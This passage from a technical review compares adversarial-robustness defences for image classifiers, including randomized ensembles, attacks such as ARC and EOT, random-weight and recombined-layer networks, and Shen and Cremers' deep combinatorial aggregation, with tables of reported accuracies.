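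Duplicating more layers improved robustness. Accuracy under transfer attack was 56.6% with only the first seven layers duplicated, which gives 128 paths, and 64.1% with all 21 duplicated. But this experiment also changed the training images, because the training could target only the duplicated layers. The version with seven duplicated layers was more accurate on ordinary images, at 91.2% against 88.5%.

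### Whether the paths fail on different images

Cai and colleagues extracted eight paths from one gated network to check whether the random choice of path mattered. The paths' robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.46 percentage points for ResNet-20 and 0.24 for VGG-16. A defender can therefore pick any path without testing several first.

The paths could have similar accuracies without failing on the same images, although the small spread weakly suggests that they often do fail on the same ones. If each path independently had a 25% chance of failing on each image, chance alone would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of about 1.4 points.

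A more informative measure would count how often two paths fail together. Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, use one to choose members for an ensemble made by pruning a single network in several ways, that is, by removing different sets of weights. Their score is

diversity = 1 − (probability that two random members both fail) / (probability that one random member fails)

If two paths each fail on 25% of images, the score is 0 when they fail on the same images and 0.75 when their failures are independent. Cai and colleagues do not report a figure of this kind.

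The preprint contains direct evidence about attacks that is missing from the 2023 paper. Cai and colleagues built adversarial examples on individual paths and tested them on other paths from the same gated network. The examples transferred less between these paths than between ordinary networks, but far more than between DVERGE members. Cai and colleagues attribute this transfer to the shared weights and conclude that the paths complement one another poorly.

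Averaging three paths from the same gated network raised accuracy under transfer attack only from 64.1% to 65.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 88.5% to 90.3%. Accuracy under white-box attack at 0.01 rose more, from 51.9% to 61.5%, so the paths are not interchangeable. Still, attacks transfer between them at a high rate, which makes them poor candidates for a defence that switches paths at random.

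Cai and colleagues built the three-network version of Ensemble-in-One in the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results by training several gated networks independently and taking each member from a different one. The improvement over a single path, such as the rise from 51.7% to 54.3% on CIFAR-100, therefore shows the benefit of separate training. This version also requires storing and running three networks, which the method was meant to avoid.

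### Interference between paths

Cai and colleagues also trained with five and eight paths per batch instead of three. The extracted path became more robust to transfer attacks but less accurate on ordinary images. They explain that each layer has to adapt to more paths at once. Training time also rises, so they settled on three.

Interference through shared weights is a plausible reason for the loss of accuracy, but it can't be the only one, because accuracy also falls in DVERGE, whose members share no weights. At a training limit of 0.07, the accuracy of DVERGE ensembles on ordinary images fell from 91.4% with three members to 90.2% with five and 89.2% with eight. In both systems, adding networks also means each one trains on more altered images, which tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images by itself. In the experiment that added the parts one by one, moving from a single network to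 a gated one raised this accuracy.

Tareen, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence of interference in *SOLAR*, which studies a different kind of shared network. Each network contains smaller versions of itself that use only a fraction of the units in every layer, rather than recombining layers from several sub-models. Earlier systems of this type gave each size its own normalization layers but made all sizes share one output layer. Tareen and colleagues gave each size its own output layer and left the other shared weights as they were.

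Tareen and colleagues tested this with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-34 that contained networks of eight sizes. The largest accuracy gains for any size were 4.71 points on ordinary images and 7.71 points under a seven-step PGD attack, though they report the best of several runs. Without adversarial training the gains were usually smaller, and on CIFAR-100 a few of the smaller networks became slightly less accurate. The extra output layers add little storage, about 0.08% for a ResNet-34 with eight sizes.

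Ensemble-in-One may have the same bottleneck. Cai and colleagues duplicate ResNet-20's 19 convolution layers but not its final layer, so all the paths end in the same output layer. They could store two versions of that layer too, but each version would still be shared by hundreds of thousands of paths, whereas each output layer in SOLAR is used by only one network. Storing a separate output layer for each of the half a million paths would take far more space than the rest of the network.

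## Attacks on randomized ensembles and the limits of randomization

Unlike Ensemble-in-One, hierarchical random switching depends on random draws at prediction time. Several researchers have studied how much protection such draws can give in a simpler system, the randomized ensemble, which stores a few complete networks and picks one at random for each query.

### Two classifiers and a coin toss

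Suppose classifiers A and B both label an image correctly, and an attacker who knows both can fool either one. The system tosses a fair coin to decide which one answers. If a single perturbation fools both, the attacker uses it and expected accuracy on the image is zero, so randomizing does not help. If no perturbation fools both, the attacker can fool only one of them at a time, and expected accuracy is one half, compared with zero for A or B alone.

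Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, measure this effect with what they call the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to be unpredictable. For one image, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool by some perturbation, minus the highest probability of failure that any single perturbation can achieve. It is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first case above and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the second. They prove that

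robust error of the randomized ensemble = average robust error of its members − average gap over all images

where robust error is the share of images misclassified under the best possible attack.

A randomized ensemble is therefore never less robust than its average member. But a defender could use the best member alone, so randomizing helps only if the average gap exceeds the difference between the members' average robust error and the best member's. Suppose that A has a robust error of 50% and B of 60%, which average 55%. If the attacker can fool either one but not both at once on 30% of images, the average gap is 15 points, and choosing between them by coin toss lowers the robust error to 40%. If there are only 6% of such images, the robust error is 52%, worse than A alone.

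### Drawing one network or averaging them all

An averaged ensemble uses the mean of A's and B's outputs, so its answer also depends on the probabilities they give. Suppose that in a two-class task, a perturbation makes A give the correct class a probability of 10%, while B still gives it 60%. The average is 35%, so the averaged ensemble is always wrong, while choosing A or B by coin toss is right half the time. If the probabilities are 45% and 90%, the average is 67.5%, so the averaged ensemble is always right, while the coin toss still fails half the time.

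For two-class tasks, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that every randomized ensemble has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. Their proof uses p(x), the probability that the randomized ensemble answers "class 1" for an image x. Each threshold t between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "class 1" whenever p(x) exceeds t. If an attacker can push p(x) down to 0.3 for an image of class 1, the randomized ensemble errs 70% of the time, and 70% of the thresholds, those from 0.3 upwards, give a classifier that errs. The same reasoning works for class 0. The robust error of the randomized ensemble therefore equals the average robust error of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them must do at least as well as the average.

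The random draw still has a use despite this result, because it runs only one member, while computing p(x) requires running every member. The proof also covers only two classes, and CIFAR-10 has ten. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, write that the two-class theory gives only limited insight into tasks with more classes.

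### The cost of sampling the paths

With two members, an attacker can compute the average gradient exactly. With 10^15 paths that is impossible, but expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only an estimate. Let ḡ be the average gradient over all paths and V the average squared distance between one path's gradient and ḡ. If the attacker draws n paths independently and averages their gradients, the expected squared error of the estimate is V/n, so the typical error is

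√(V/n)

The error shrinks as 1/√n, and the number of possible paths, M^L, does not appear in the formula. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll of 1,000 people hardly depends on whether the country has five million inhabitants or 300 million.

The error does depend on how much the gradients differ. Suppose they all have length 1 and the average cosine similarity between two of them is c, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Then ḡ has a squared length of c and V is 1 − c, so the error as a share of the length of ḡ is √((1 − c)/(cn)). The table gives this share for several values of c and n.

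| Average similarity (c) | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 0.99 | 0.31 |

Diverse gradients therefore increase the number of draws an attack needs, but only to hundreds or thousands. An iterated attack can also draw new paths at every step, so random errors partly cancel over the steps. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* reports no significant gain from more than ten draws per step, although the large step size it used may have hidden one.

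### The argument for randomization

A good estimate of the average gradient helps an attacker only if that gradient points towards a successful attack. The best-known experiment in favour of randomization turned out to depend on the assumption that it does. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) describe adversarial examples in two-class classification as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who chooses perturbations. The attacker incurs a small penalty based on either how many images the attack changes or how far it moves them.

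Pinot and colleagues prove that no deterministic classifier and attack are each the best reply to the other. Once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes better. They also prove that every deterministic classifier does worse than a random mix of itself and a second classifier that is the best reply to the attack on the first. Attacks on one should then fail on the other.

This is compatible with the threshold result because the attacker in that proof faces no penalty for altering an image. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker can incur the full penalty even when the alteration works only half the time, which favours a defender who randomizes.

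Boosted adversarial training (BAT), a practical method for building a randomized ensemble, trains one network adversarially, then trains a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples built against the first. The system randomly picks the first network 80% of the time and the second 20%. On CIFAR-10, under a PGD attack at 8/255 that averaged exactly over both networks, the pair reached 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, the pair's accuracy was 80% and the single network's was 83%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 26% to 40%. The pair also did better under the C&W attack on both datasets, except for a tie on CIFAR-10 at the smallest of the three perturbation limits.

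These experiments followed the usual advice for testing random defences. The attack accounted for the random draw, ran for 100 steps and used a sensible step size.

### Why the average gradient can mislead

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Hassan Dbouk and Naresh Shanbhag showed that PGD on the average loss, which they call adaptive PGD, can miss perturbations that fool the ensemble. They first analysed linear two-class classifiers, for which the gradient of the average loss is a weighted sum of the members' weight vectors. Each step of adaptive PGD is therefore the same as a step of ordinary PGD against a single "auxiliary" classifier with those summed weights. This classifier may be unlike any member of the ensemble.

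For example, suppose an image is a point on a plane and the attacker can move it by at most 1. Classifier A fails if the point moves at least 0.9 to the right, and B fails if it moves at least 0.9 upwards. Fooling both would take a move of 1.27, which is too long, so the best attack fools one of them and leaves expected accuracy at 50%. But the average gradient points along the diagonal. A diagonal move of length 1 goes only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither, so the accuracy measured with adaptive PGD is 100%.

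Running the attack for longer would not correct this, because the diagonal move, which nearly fools both classifiers, raises the average loss more than the move that fools A. With the standard logistic loss and outputs equal to the distance from the boundary, the average losses are 0.60 and 0.54.

Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore designed an attack called ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), which deals with the members one at a time:

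1. Take the members in order of their probability of being drawn, starting with the most likely.
2. Treat the current member as linear near the image and find its closest decision boundary.
3. Add enough movement in that direction to cross the boundary, then rescale the perturbation to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new perturbation only if it does not raise the expected accuracy of the whole ensemble.

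For neural networks, ARC repeats this loop many times with small steps, because a network is only roughly linear near an image. In the example above, it would first fool A and then switch to a perturbation that fools B instead, so expected accuracy would still be 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear two-class members that all classify an image correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one member whenever such a perturbation exists. It doesn't always find the best perturbation.

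### ARC against pairs of networks

They then trained pairs of networks with BAT and attacked them with both methods. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | BAT pair, adaptive PGD | BAT pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
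| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Every pair looks about 9 to 15 points more robust than the single network under adaptive PGD, but is about 3 to 6 points less robust under ARC. The same reversal occurred on SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, a single ResNet-18 had 24.33% accuracy, while the pair had 35.92% under adaptive PGD and 19.54% under ARC. The reversal also occurred when Dbouk and Shanbhag limited the straight-line distance between the images instead of the largest change to a colour value.

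The single networks were attacked with PGD rather than ARC, so this comparison is not quite fair to the pairs. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of drawing each network in a ResNet-20 pair while attacking with ARC. Robust accuracy was highest when the system always used the adversarially trained network, so adding the second network lowered it.

The 61.10% for the ResNet-20 pair also can't be its true robust accuracy. The system drew the adversarially trained network about 90% of the time. An attacker who ran PGD on that network alone would reduce the pair's accuracy to at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%, even if the other network made no errors. The same calculation gives an upper limit of about 54% for the pair that Pinot and colleagues reported at 55%, assuming that their single network was also the first member of the pair.

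Adding ten random restarts to adaptive PGD did not make the attack more effective. The ResNet-20 pair's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than without restarts. Restarts let the attacker choose the perturbation with the highest average loss, but that perturbation may fool fewer members than one with a lower loss, as in the example on the plane.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested random draws from three DVERGE networks, each trained to resist attacks on the others. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted another member. If the attacker could do no better than target one member at a time, the random draw would be about 58% accurate. Its measured accuracy was 43.36% under adaptive PGD and 14.88% under ARC. Low transferability did not prevent the attacker from finding perturbations that fooled several networks at once, as Adam and colleagues also found with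 their eight arrangements of LeNet.

### Limits of the attacks

When only a very small region of permitted perturbations fools two classifiers at once, ARC can miss it and fool only one. In *Lattice Climber Attack*, Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) attacked two linear classifiers while varying the angle between their decision boundaries. ARC did better at some angles and adaptive PGD at others. Their new attack looks for larger and larger groups of members with a common weakness, and it did better at fooling several members simultaneously.

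No efficient method can be expected to find the best attack every time. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) and *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) both show that the problem is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers. The second also notes that an attack on the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective. This hardness does little to protect the defender, because an attacker needs only a good perturbation, not the best one. But because the best attack may not have been found, any published robust accuracy for a randomized ensemble is only an upper limit on the true value, and a better attack may give a lower figure.

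Gnecco Heredia and colleagues list several random defences that proved much weaker than their designers had reported, including one that won a 2017 competition and another that a simple adaptation of AutoAttack defeated. RobustBench excludes models that use randomness at prediction time, on the grounds that randomness mostly makes gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

### How much a randomized ensemble can gain

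A year after introducing ARC, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random draw does help. With two classifiers, a draw beats the better one only if

share of images on which the attacker can fool either but not both > difference between their robust errors

If this holds, it is best to choose between the two classifiers with equal probability. Otherwise, the defender should always use the more robust one. Uneven probabilities, such as the 90% and 10% in the BAT pairs, are never the only best choice.

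They also found limits for any number of classifiers. If the robust errors are e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e_K, the robust error of the draw is at most e_K and at least the smallest of

e₁, e₂/2, e₃/3, …, e_K/K

The upper limit guarantees that a draw is never less robust than its worst member, whereas averaging the members' outputs does not guarantee this. The lower limit describes the ideal case, in which no perturbation fools two members at once. If five networks each have a robust error of 58%, a draw among them could in principle have a robust error as low as 11.6%.

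The lower limit also explains the failure of BAT. Its second network is never trained to resist attacks on itself, so e₂ is about 1. Even under ideal conditions, choosing at random between such a network and a ResNet-20 with a robust error of 54% could not give a robust accuracy above 50%. A second member helps only if its robust error is less than twice that of the first.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a training method called BARRE. It begins with an adversarially trained network. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples built against the whole randomized ensemble, including the new network. During training, the method recalculates how often the system should draw each member. The next table compares BARRE with the simpler approach of drawing from independently, adversarially trained networks. The figures are CIFAR-10 accuracy,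 first on ordinary images and then under ARC at 8/255.

| Network | One network | Independent networks | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 members) | 73.18%, 41.99% | 73.90%, 45.77% | 76.28%, 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 (5 members) | 79.01%, 46.22% | 78.89%, 49.57% | 79.55%, 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 (4 members) | 80.96%, 48.72% | 80.99%, 51.43% | 83.54%, 52.13% |

A random draw can therefore add some robustness even under ARC. BARRE gains 3.4 to 5.4 points over a single network, but most of this also comes from drawing between independent networks. The gains are small compared with the theoretical limit. If the five independent ResNet-20s are all about as robust as the single one, their average robust error is 58%, and the draw lowers it only to 54%. The formula of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues then gives an average gap of about 4 points, so a single perturbation nearly always fools most of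 the members that the attacker could fool separately.

The main benefit of drawing one member at random is that it saves computation. Four-member BARRE ensembles were about as robust as ensembles of the same size that averaged their members' outputs, and used a quarter of the computation per query. Both kinds had to store four networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that a larger single network can be as robust as the averaged ensemble for the same computation. The best network on RobustBench is more than 20 points more robust than any ensemble in the table.

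### Applying these results to recombined layers

These experiments used two to five separately stored networks, while the systems in the earlier sections have between a hundred and 10^15 paths that share layers. No independent researchers appear to have published an attack on a defence that recombines layers or blocks, so the two kinds of system can be compared only by reasoning.

The sampling argument applies fully to recombined networks, as does the matching penny gap formula, which holds for any collection of classifiers. Choosing a path at random improves robustness only to the extent that the attacker can fool many paths separately but not together. Shared layers probably make this rarer. If five networks that share no layers have a gap of only about 4 points, paths that share half their layers may well have a smaller one.

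The lower limit, however, is almost uninformative for recombined layers because it ignores how much the paths overlap. With 524,288 equally robust paths, it allows a robust error close to zero. In the 30×30 version of hierarchical random switching, suppose that a perturbation that fools one path also fools every path with the same first block. The 900 paths would then behave like 30 networks, and the lower limit would be e/30 instead of e/900.

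ARC would need changes, since it runs through every member and calculates the ensemble's exact accuracy after each move. An attacker could run it on a sample of paths instead, but the accuracy estimate would be noisy. With 100 paths, its standard error on one image can be as high as 5 percentage points, which is more than the effect of fooling one more path. The perturbation might also overfit the sampled paths and fail on new ones. Drawing a new sample at each step would reduce this risk but make it harder to tell whether a move had helped.

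The criticism of adaptive PGD applies to systems that use one random path for each prediction. Random layer sampling averages ten paths, so EOT with enough paths is a reasonable attack on it. A full test of hierarchical random switching, which uses a single path, would need both EOT and an attack like ARC.

### Random weights

Other defences create many networks from one set of weights by making some of the weights random. In 2023, Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, added a layer of random weights just before the first convolution of an adversarially trained network. (Dong also led the work on random normalization layers.) For each query, the system draws every random weight as

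w = μ + σδ

where δ is a new random number from a standard normal distribution. Training adjusts the mean μ and the spread σ. Because δ varies continuously, the number of possible networks is infinite.

Without a constraint, training reduced σ almost to zero for most weights, which removed most of the randomness. Ma and colleagues therefore keep the total spread above a minimum that they derived from the similarity of the gradients. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

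| Version | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random weights | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| Random weights, no minimum spread | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| Random weights, minimum spread | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

The last figure is suspect because it would put this small network level with the best on RobustBench. With a minimum spread, accuracy also rises from FGSM to PGD to AutoAttack, whereas for the network without random weights it falls as the attack gets stronger. A one-step attack that beats an iterated one is a standard warning sign. In the test procedure that Ma and colleagues describe, the attacker works against one draw of the weights and the system then classifies the image with another, as in the main tests of random layer sampling. None of the attacks they list averages its gradients over several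 draws. EOT should take little computation here, since all the draws share every weight after the random layer.

Adding more randomness did not help. With random weights both before and after the first convolution, accuracy under PGD fell to 49.52%, lower than with no random weights at all. Random weights later in the network also gave less protection than those at the start. This fits Adam and colleagues' finding that arrangements with different early processing were harder to attack together.

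### Different weights and different inputs

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates many networks by varying the weights of one. It is designed to protect the object detectors in self-driving cars, which locate and name the things in a camera's picture. An attacker might stick a printed patch on or near a stop sign so that the detector misses the sign. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns random numbers into small changes to the detector's weights, producing ten different detectors for each video frame. In the comparison below, the system accepts an object if any of the ten detects it, so the attacker has to fool all ten at once rather than a single detector drawn at random.

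Wu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes the detectors' weights apart, but different weights alone gave little protection. They therefore also rearranged the pixels within small blocks of the image, in a different order for each detector, and trained each detector on its rearranged images. The table gives the share of patch attacks on stop signs that succeeded and the mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy on ordinary images.

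| Version | Attack success | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Different weights only | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Rearranged pixels only | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

The two kinds of variation were much more effective together than separately. They also caused many false detections, but combining the ten outputs more selectively brought the precision score back to 0.541. Stronger pressure on the weights could not replace rearranging the pixels, because it lowered attack success only up to a point, while accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply.

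This is weaker evidence against recombined layers than it may seem. AdROD's detectors are all small modifications of one network, whereas recombined paths take whole layers from networks that may have started from different random weights. A printed patch also differs from a faint change to every pixel. Still, a designer of a layer-recombining defence could easily test the same idea by giving each sub-model's first layer its own rearrangement of the input.

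Wu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the hypernetwork and optimizes the patch against freshly generated detectors. Attack success was 19.5% when the attacker knew only the original detector, 25.7% when the patch was optimized against two generated detectors at each step, and 15.3% with ten. They attribute the drop with ten to the difficulty of optimizing a patch against more detectors. But a larger sample should give a better estimate of what fools the full system, and the ten-detector patch also fooled the original detector only 22.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the two-detector patch. The ten-detector optimization had probably not converged, so a longer attack might do better than 25.7%.

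## Deep combinatorial aggregation (2022): how large the swapped parts should be

In *Deep Combinatorial Aggregation*, Shen and Cremers (2022) recombined networks to get more trustworthy estimates of confidence, because a classifier can make confident mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. They were not trying to defend against adversarial examples. A deep ensemble copies whole networks, and they tested copying smaller parts. The hierarchical random switching team had already compared parts of one, two and three blocks. Shen and Cremers covered a much wider range, from a single channel (one of the feature maps that a convolution layer produces) to the complete network, and trained every version in the same way.

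### Training the parts together

For each batch of images, the method picks one version of every part at random, runs the batch through the resulting path and computes the gradient for the parts on it. With M sub-models, it repeats these three steps M times per batch, then averages the gradients and updates the weights once. If M is 5, each version of a part is on one path per batch on average, but in about a third of batches it is on none of the five paths ((4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.33). At prediction time, the method draws several paths and averages their outputs.

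Each path has to give the correct label by itself. Random layer sampling corrected only the average of three paths, which lets their predictions differ a little more.

### What free recombination assumes

Shen and Cremers explain the difficulty with Bayes' rule. For weights θ,

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · p(labels | images, θ)

The prior p(θ) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The last term, the likelihood, is the probability that a network with these weights gives to the correct labels. Picking each layer independently makes sense only if the left side splits into one factor per layer:

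p(θ | data) ∝ φ₁(θ₁) · φ₂(θ₂) · … · φ_L(θ_L)

The prior usually splits this way. Weight decay, the common practice of pulling weights towards zero during training, corresponds to a prior that treats every weight separately. But the likelihood doesn't split, because the output depends on all the layers at once.

The problem appears even in a network with two layers of one weight each. The network outputs w₂w₁x and the correct output is x, so any two weights whose product is 1 are perfect. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) uses the same network to study weight averaging. If sub-model A has w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0.5, and sub-model B has w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, both are perfect. But the two mixed paths output 4x and 0.25x, because the right value for each weight depends on the other.

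Joint training removes the errors at a price, as simple algebra shows. Let the first layer have versions a and a′ and the second b and b′. If all four paths have to be correct, then

ab = ab′ = a′b = a′b′ = 1

and so a = a′ and b = b′. Recombination now works perfectly and gains nothing, because the four paths are the same network. Real layers have many more weights, so two versions can differ and still suit the same neighbours. In the measurements of Hurtik and colleagues, for instance, the divergence between paths stayed above zero. But every boundary between swapped parts adds some pressure of this kind, and larger parts mean fewer boundaries.

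### Neurons in a different order

Separately trained networks can fail to fit together even if they compute exactly the same function. Take two networks that tell cats from trucks, each with two hidden units:

| Network | Unit 1 responds to | Unit 2 responds to | "Cat" score comes from | "Truck" score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fur | wheels | unit 1 | unit 2 |
| B | wheels | fur | unit 2 | unit 1 |

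Both networks classify every picture identically. But a path that combines A's first layer with B's second gets every picture wrong, although each layer came from a perfect network. A picture of a cat activates unit 1, which B's second layer uses as evidence of wheels, so the path outputs "truck".

The units in a 16-unit hidden layer can be ordered in 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same order. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) describes methods that rearrange one network's neurons to match another's without changing the function it computes. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that one of these, Git Re-Basin, worked for two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. However, *WASH* (Fournier, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2024) reports that such methods rarely work in practice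 and often produce a network worse than the ones it came from.

Joint training keeps the order of units consistent at the boundary between two parts. A version of the first layer with its units in a different order would give wrong answers with every version of the second layer, so training corrects it. Within a part that contains several layers, the order can still vary between versions, because those layers always stay together. This variation doesn't harm predictions, but it matters a great deal when averaging weights.

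Adilova and colleagues found that layers depend on one another less than these examples suggest, at least when only one layer is changed. They trained pairs of ResNet-18s separately on CIFAR-10, without the usual normalization layers, and replaced one layer of a network with the average of the two versions. Averaging any single layer hardly raised the loss, but averaging all the layers did serious damage. When they averaged more and more layers, starting from either end, the damage came mainly from the middle of the network. These results suggest that mismatches become harmful mainly when there are many of them, but they don't show that a single swap is harmless, because swapping a layer changes its weights twice as much as averaging does.

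### Five sizes of part

Shen and Cremers tested five sizes of swapped part on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-20 and five sub-models. A residual block is a short group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. A trunk is a longer stretch of layers that runs from one change in the signal's size to the next. The table gives accuracy with the ordinary loss alone and with an added consistency loss, which penalizes differences between the paths' predictions. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln of the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better. The path counts are estimates based on ResNet-20's usual layout.

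| Swapped part | Possible paths | Accuracy, ordinary loss | Accuracy, consistency loss | NLL, ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | far more than 10^14 | 93.36% | 93.24% | 0.219 |
| Layer | about 10^14 | 93.42% | 93.39% | 0.226 |
| Residual block | about 49 million | 93.75% | 93.57% | 0.208 |
| Trunk | 125 to 625 | 94.54% | 94.41% | 0.168 |
| Whole network | 5 | 94.95% | 94.81% | 0.160 |

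A single network with standard training reached 92.64% accuracy, with an NLL of 0.251, and a deep ensemble of five reached 94.34%, with an NLL of 0.175. Accuracy therefore rose with the size of the swapped parts, while the number of paths fell from more than a hundred trillion to five. Swapping single layers improved on one network by less than half as much as the deep ensemble did, although both systems store five networks. It was also hardly better than SWAG, which reached 93.29% by drawing networks from a distribution fitted to the weights of a single training run.

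The best version uses five complete networks without recombining their parts, so it is a deep ensemble trained on a different schedule. Shen and Cremers use the consistency loss for their main whole-network result, 94.81%, because it gives better probabilities, though the ordinary loss gives slightly higher accuracy. Among the versions that recombine parts, only trunk swapping beat the deep ensemble, by 0.20 points, or 20 of the 10,000 test images. Accuracy varied between training runs by 0.08 points for trunk swapping and 0.17 for the deep ensemble, so the lead is small but may be real. On house numbers (SVHN), the two nearly tied, at 96.98% and 96.94%, and the whole-network version reached 97.13%.

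Small parts probably did worse because paths built from them cross more boundaries between parts. A path through ResNet-20 crosses about 19 boundaries if layers are swapped, but only two or three if trunks are. Hierarchical random switching was also less accurate on ordinary images with three blocks than with two. Overlap between paths can't explain the difference, because with five versions of each part, two random paths share a fifth of their weights on average, whether the parts are channels or trunks.

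Shen and Cremers tested only the whole-network version on two larger classifiers, VGG-16 and DenseNet-40. It beat the deep ensemble by 0.15 and 0.26 points, respectively, but these results add nothing to the evidence on recombination. Neither does their one experiment outside image classification, on sorting news articles by topic. There the whole-network version reached 92.13% with the ordinary loss, compared with 91.92% for the deep ensemble, but with the consistency loss it fell to 91.40%, slightly below a single network.

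### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Shen and Cremers also used CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with corruptions such as noise and blur at five levels of severity. The whole-network version did best overall. Trunk swapping was about as accurate as the deep ensemble and usually had a better NLL, but it did worse on Brier score and expected calibration error. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Expected calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about a group of images and gets 85% of them right, the error for that group is 5 percentage points.

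These measures can disagree because NLL penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 10% and one wrong class the other 90%. If the probability of the correct class drops to 0.1% and the wrong class gets the rest, the NLL for that image triples, from 2.3 to 6.9, but the Brier score rises only from 1.6 to 2.0. Trunk swapping may therefore have produced fewer extreme mistakes but less accurate confidence overall.

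Another test measured how well the networks trained on CIFAR-10 distinguish its test images from pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher familiarity score than a random house number. It also gives the share of house numbers that score above the threshold when 95% of the CIFAR-10 images do.

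| System | AUROC | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.0% | 18.0% |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 14.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 14.0% |
| Trunk swapping | 93.0% | 11.5% |
| Whole-network version | 93.4% | 10.8% |

Trunk swapping's AUROC is 0.5 points higher than the deep ensemble's, which is less than the variation between training runs (0.9 to 1.0 points). Its lead in rejecting house numbers is 2.5 points, only slightly more than the variation of about 2 points. Shen and Cremers did not run either test with smaller parts, so these results don't show how swapping individual layers would perform.

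"Deep Combinatorial Aggregation" does not test any adversarial attack. Good results on corrupted images don't show resistance to attack, because the noise and blur aren't designed to fool the network. Work on Random Self-Ensemble and similar defences showed that a system can cope well with random noise and still lose much of its accuracy when an attacker alters the input.

### How much training each system received

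Each path uses only one version of each part, so each version is trained less often. Shen and Cremers found it best to compensate by increasing the number of epochs, or passes through the training data, and the number of paths trained on each batch. They trained a standard network for 200 epochs. With three sub-models, they used 600 epochs and three paths per batch, which takes nine times the computation. By the same rule, the five sub-models in their main experiments took 1,000 epochs with five paths per batch, or 25 times the computation of a standard network.

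The paper describes the deep ensemble only as five separate base networks and doesn't say how long they were trained. Presumably each had the standard 200 epochs. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also says that training a deep ensemble of M members takes M times as much computation as training one network. If so, the deep ensemble received 5 times the standard amount of training and deep combinatorial aggregation received 25 times. Each version of a part would then have had five times as much training as the corresponding part of a deep ensemble member.

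The extra training could explain trunk swapping's 0.20-point lead over the deep ensemble. It could also explain why layer swapping improves as the number of sub-models rises from two to five, since training computation rises from 4 to 25 times the standard amount over the same range. It does not affect the comparison between sizes, because all five sizes appear to have had the same schedule.

The whole-network version with the ordinary loss shows the effect of the schedule alone, because its five networks neither exchange parts nor learn from one another's predictions. Their averaged predictions were 0.61 points more accurate than the deep ensemble's, even though the individual networks were less accurate than a standard one (89.64% against 92.64%). Averaging roughly halved their error rate, from 10.36% to 5.05%. If the deep ensemble's members were as good as the standard network, averaging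 reduced their error rate by only about a quarter, from 7.36% to 5.66%. The networks in the whole-network version must therefore have made different mistakes much more often than those in the deep ensemble.

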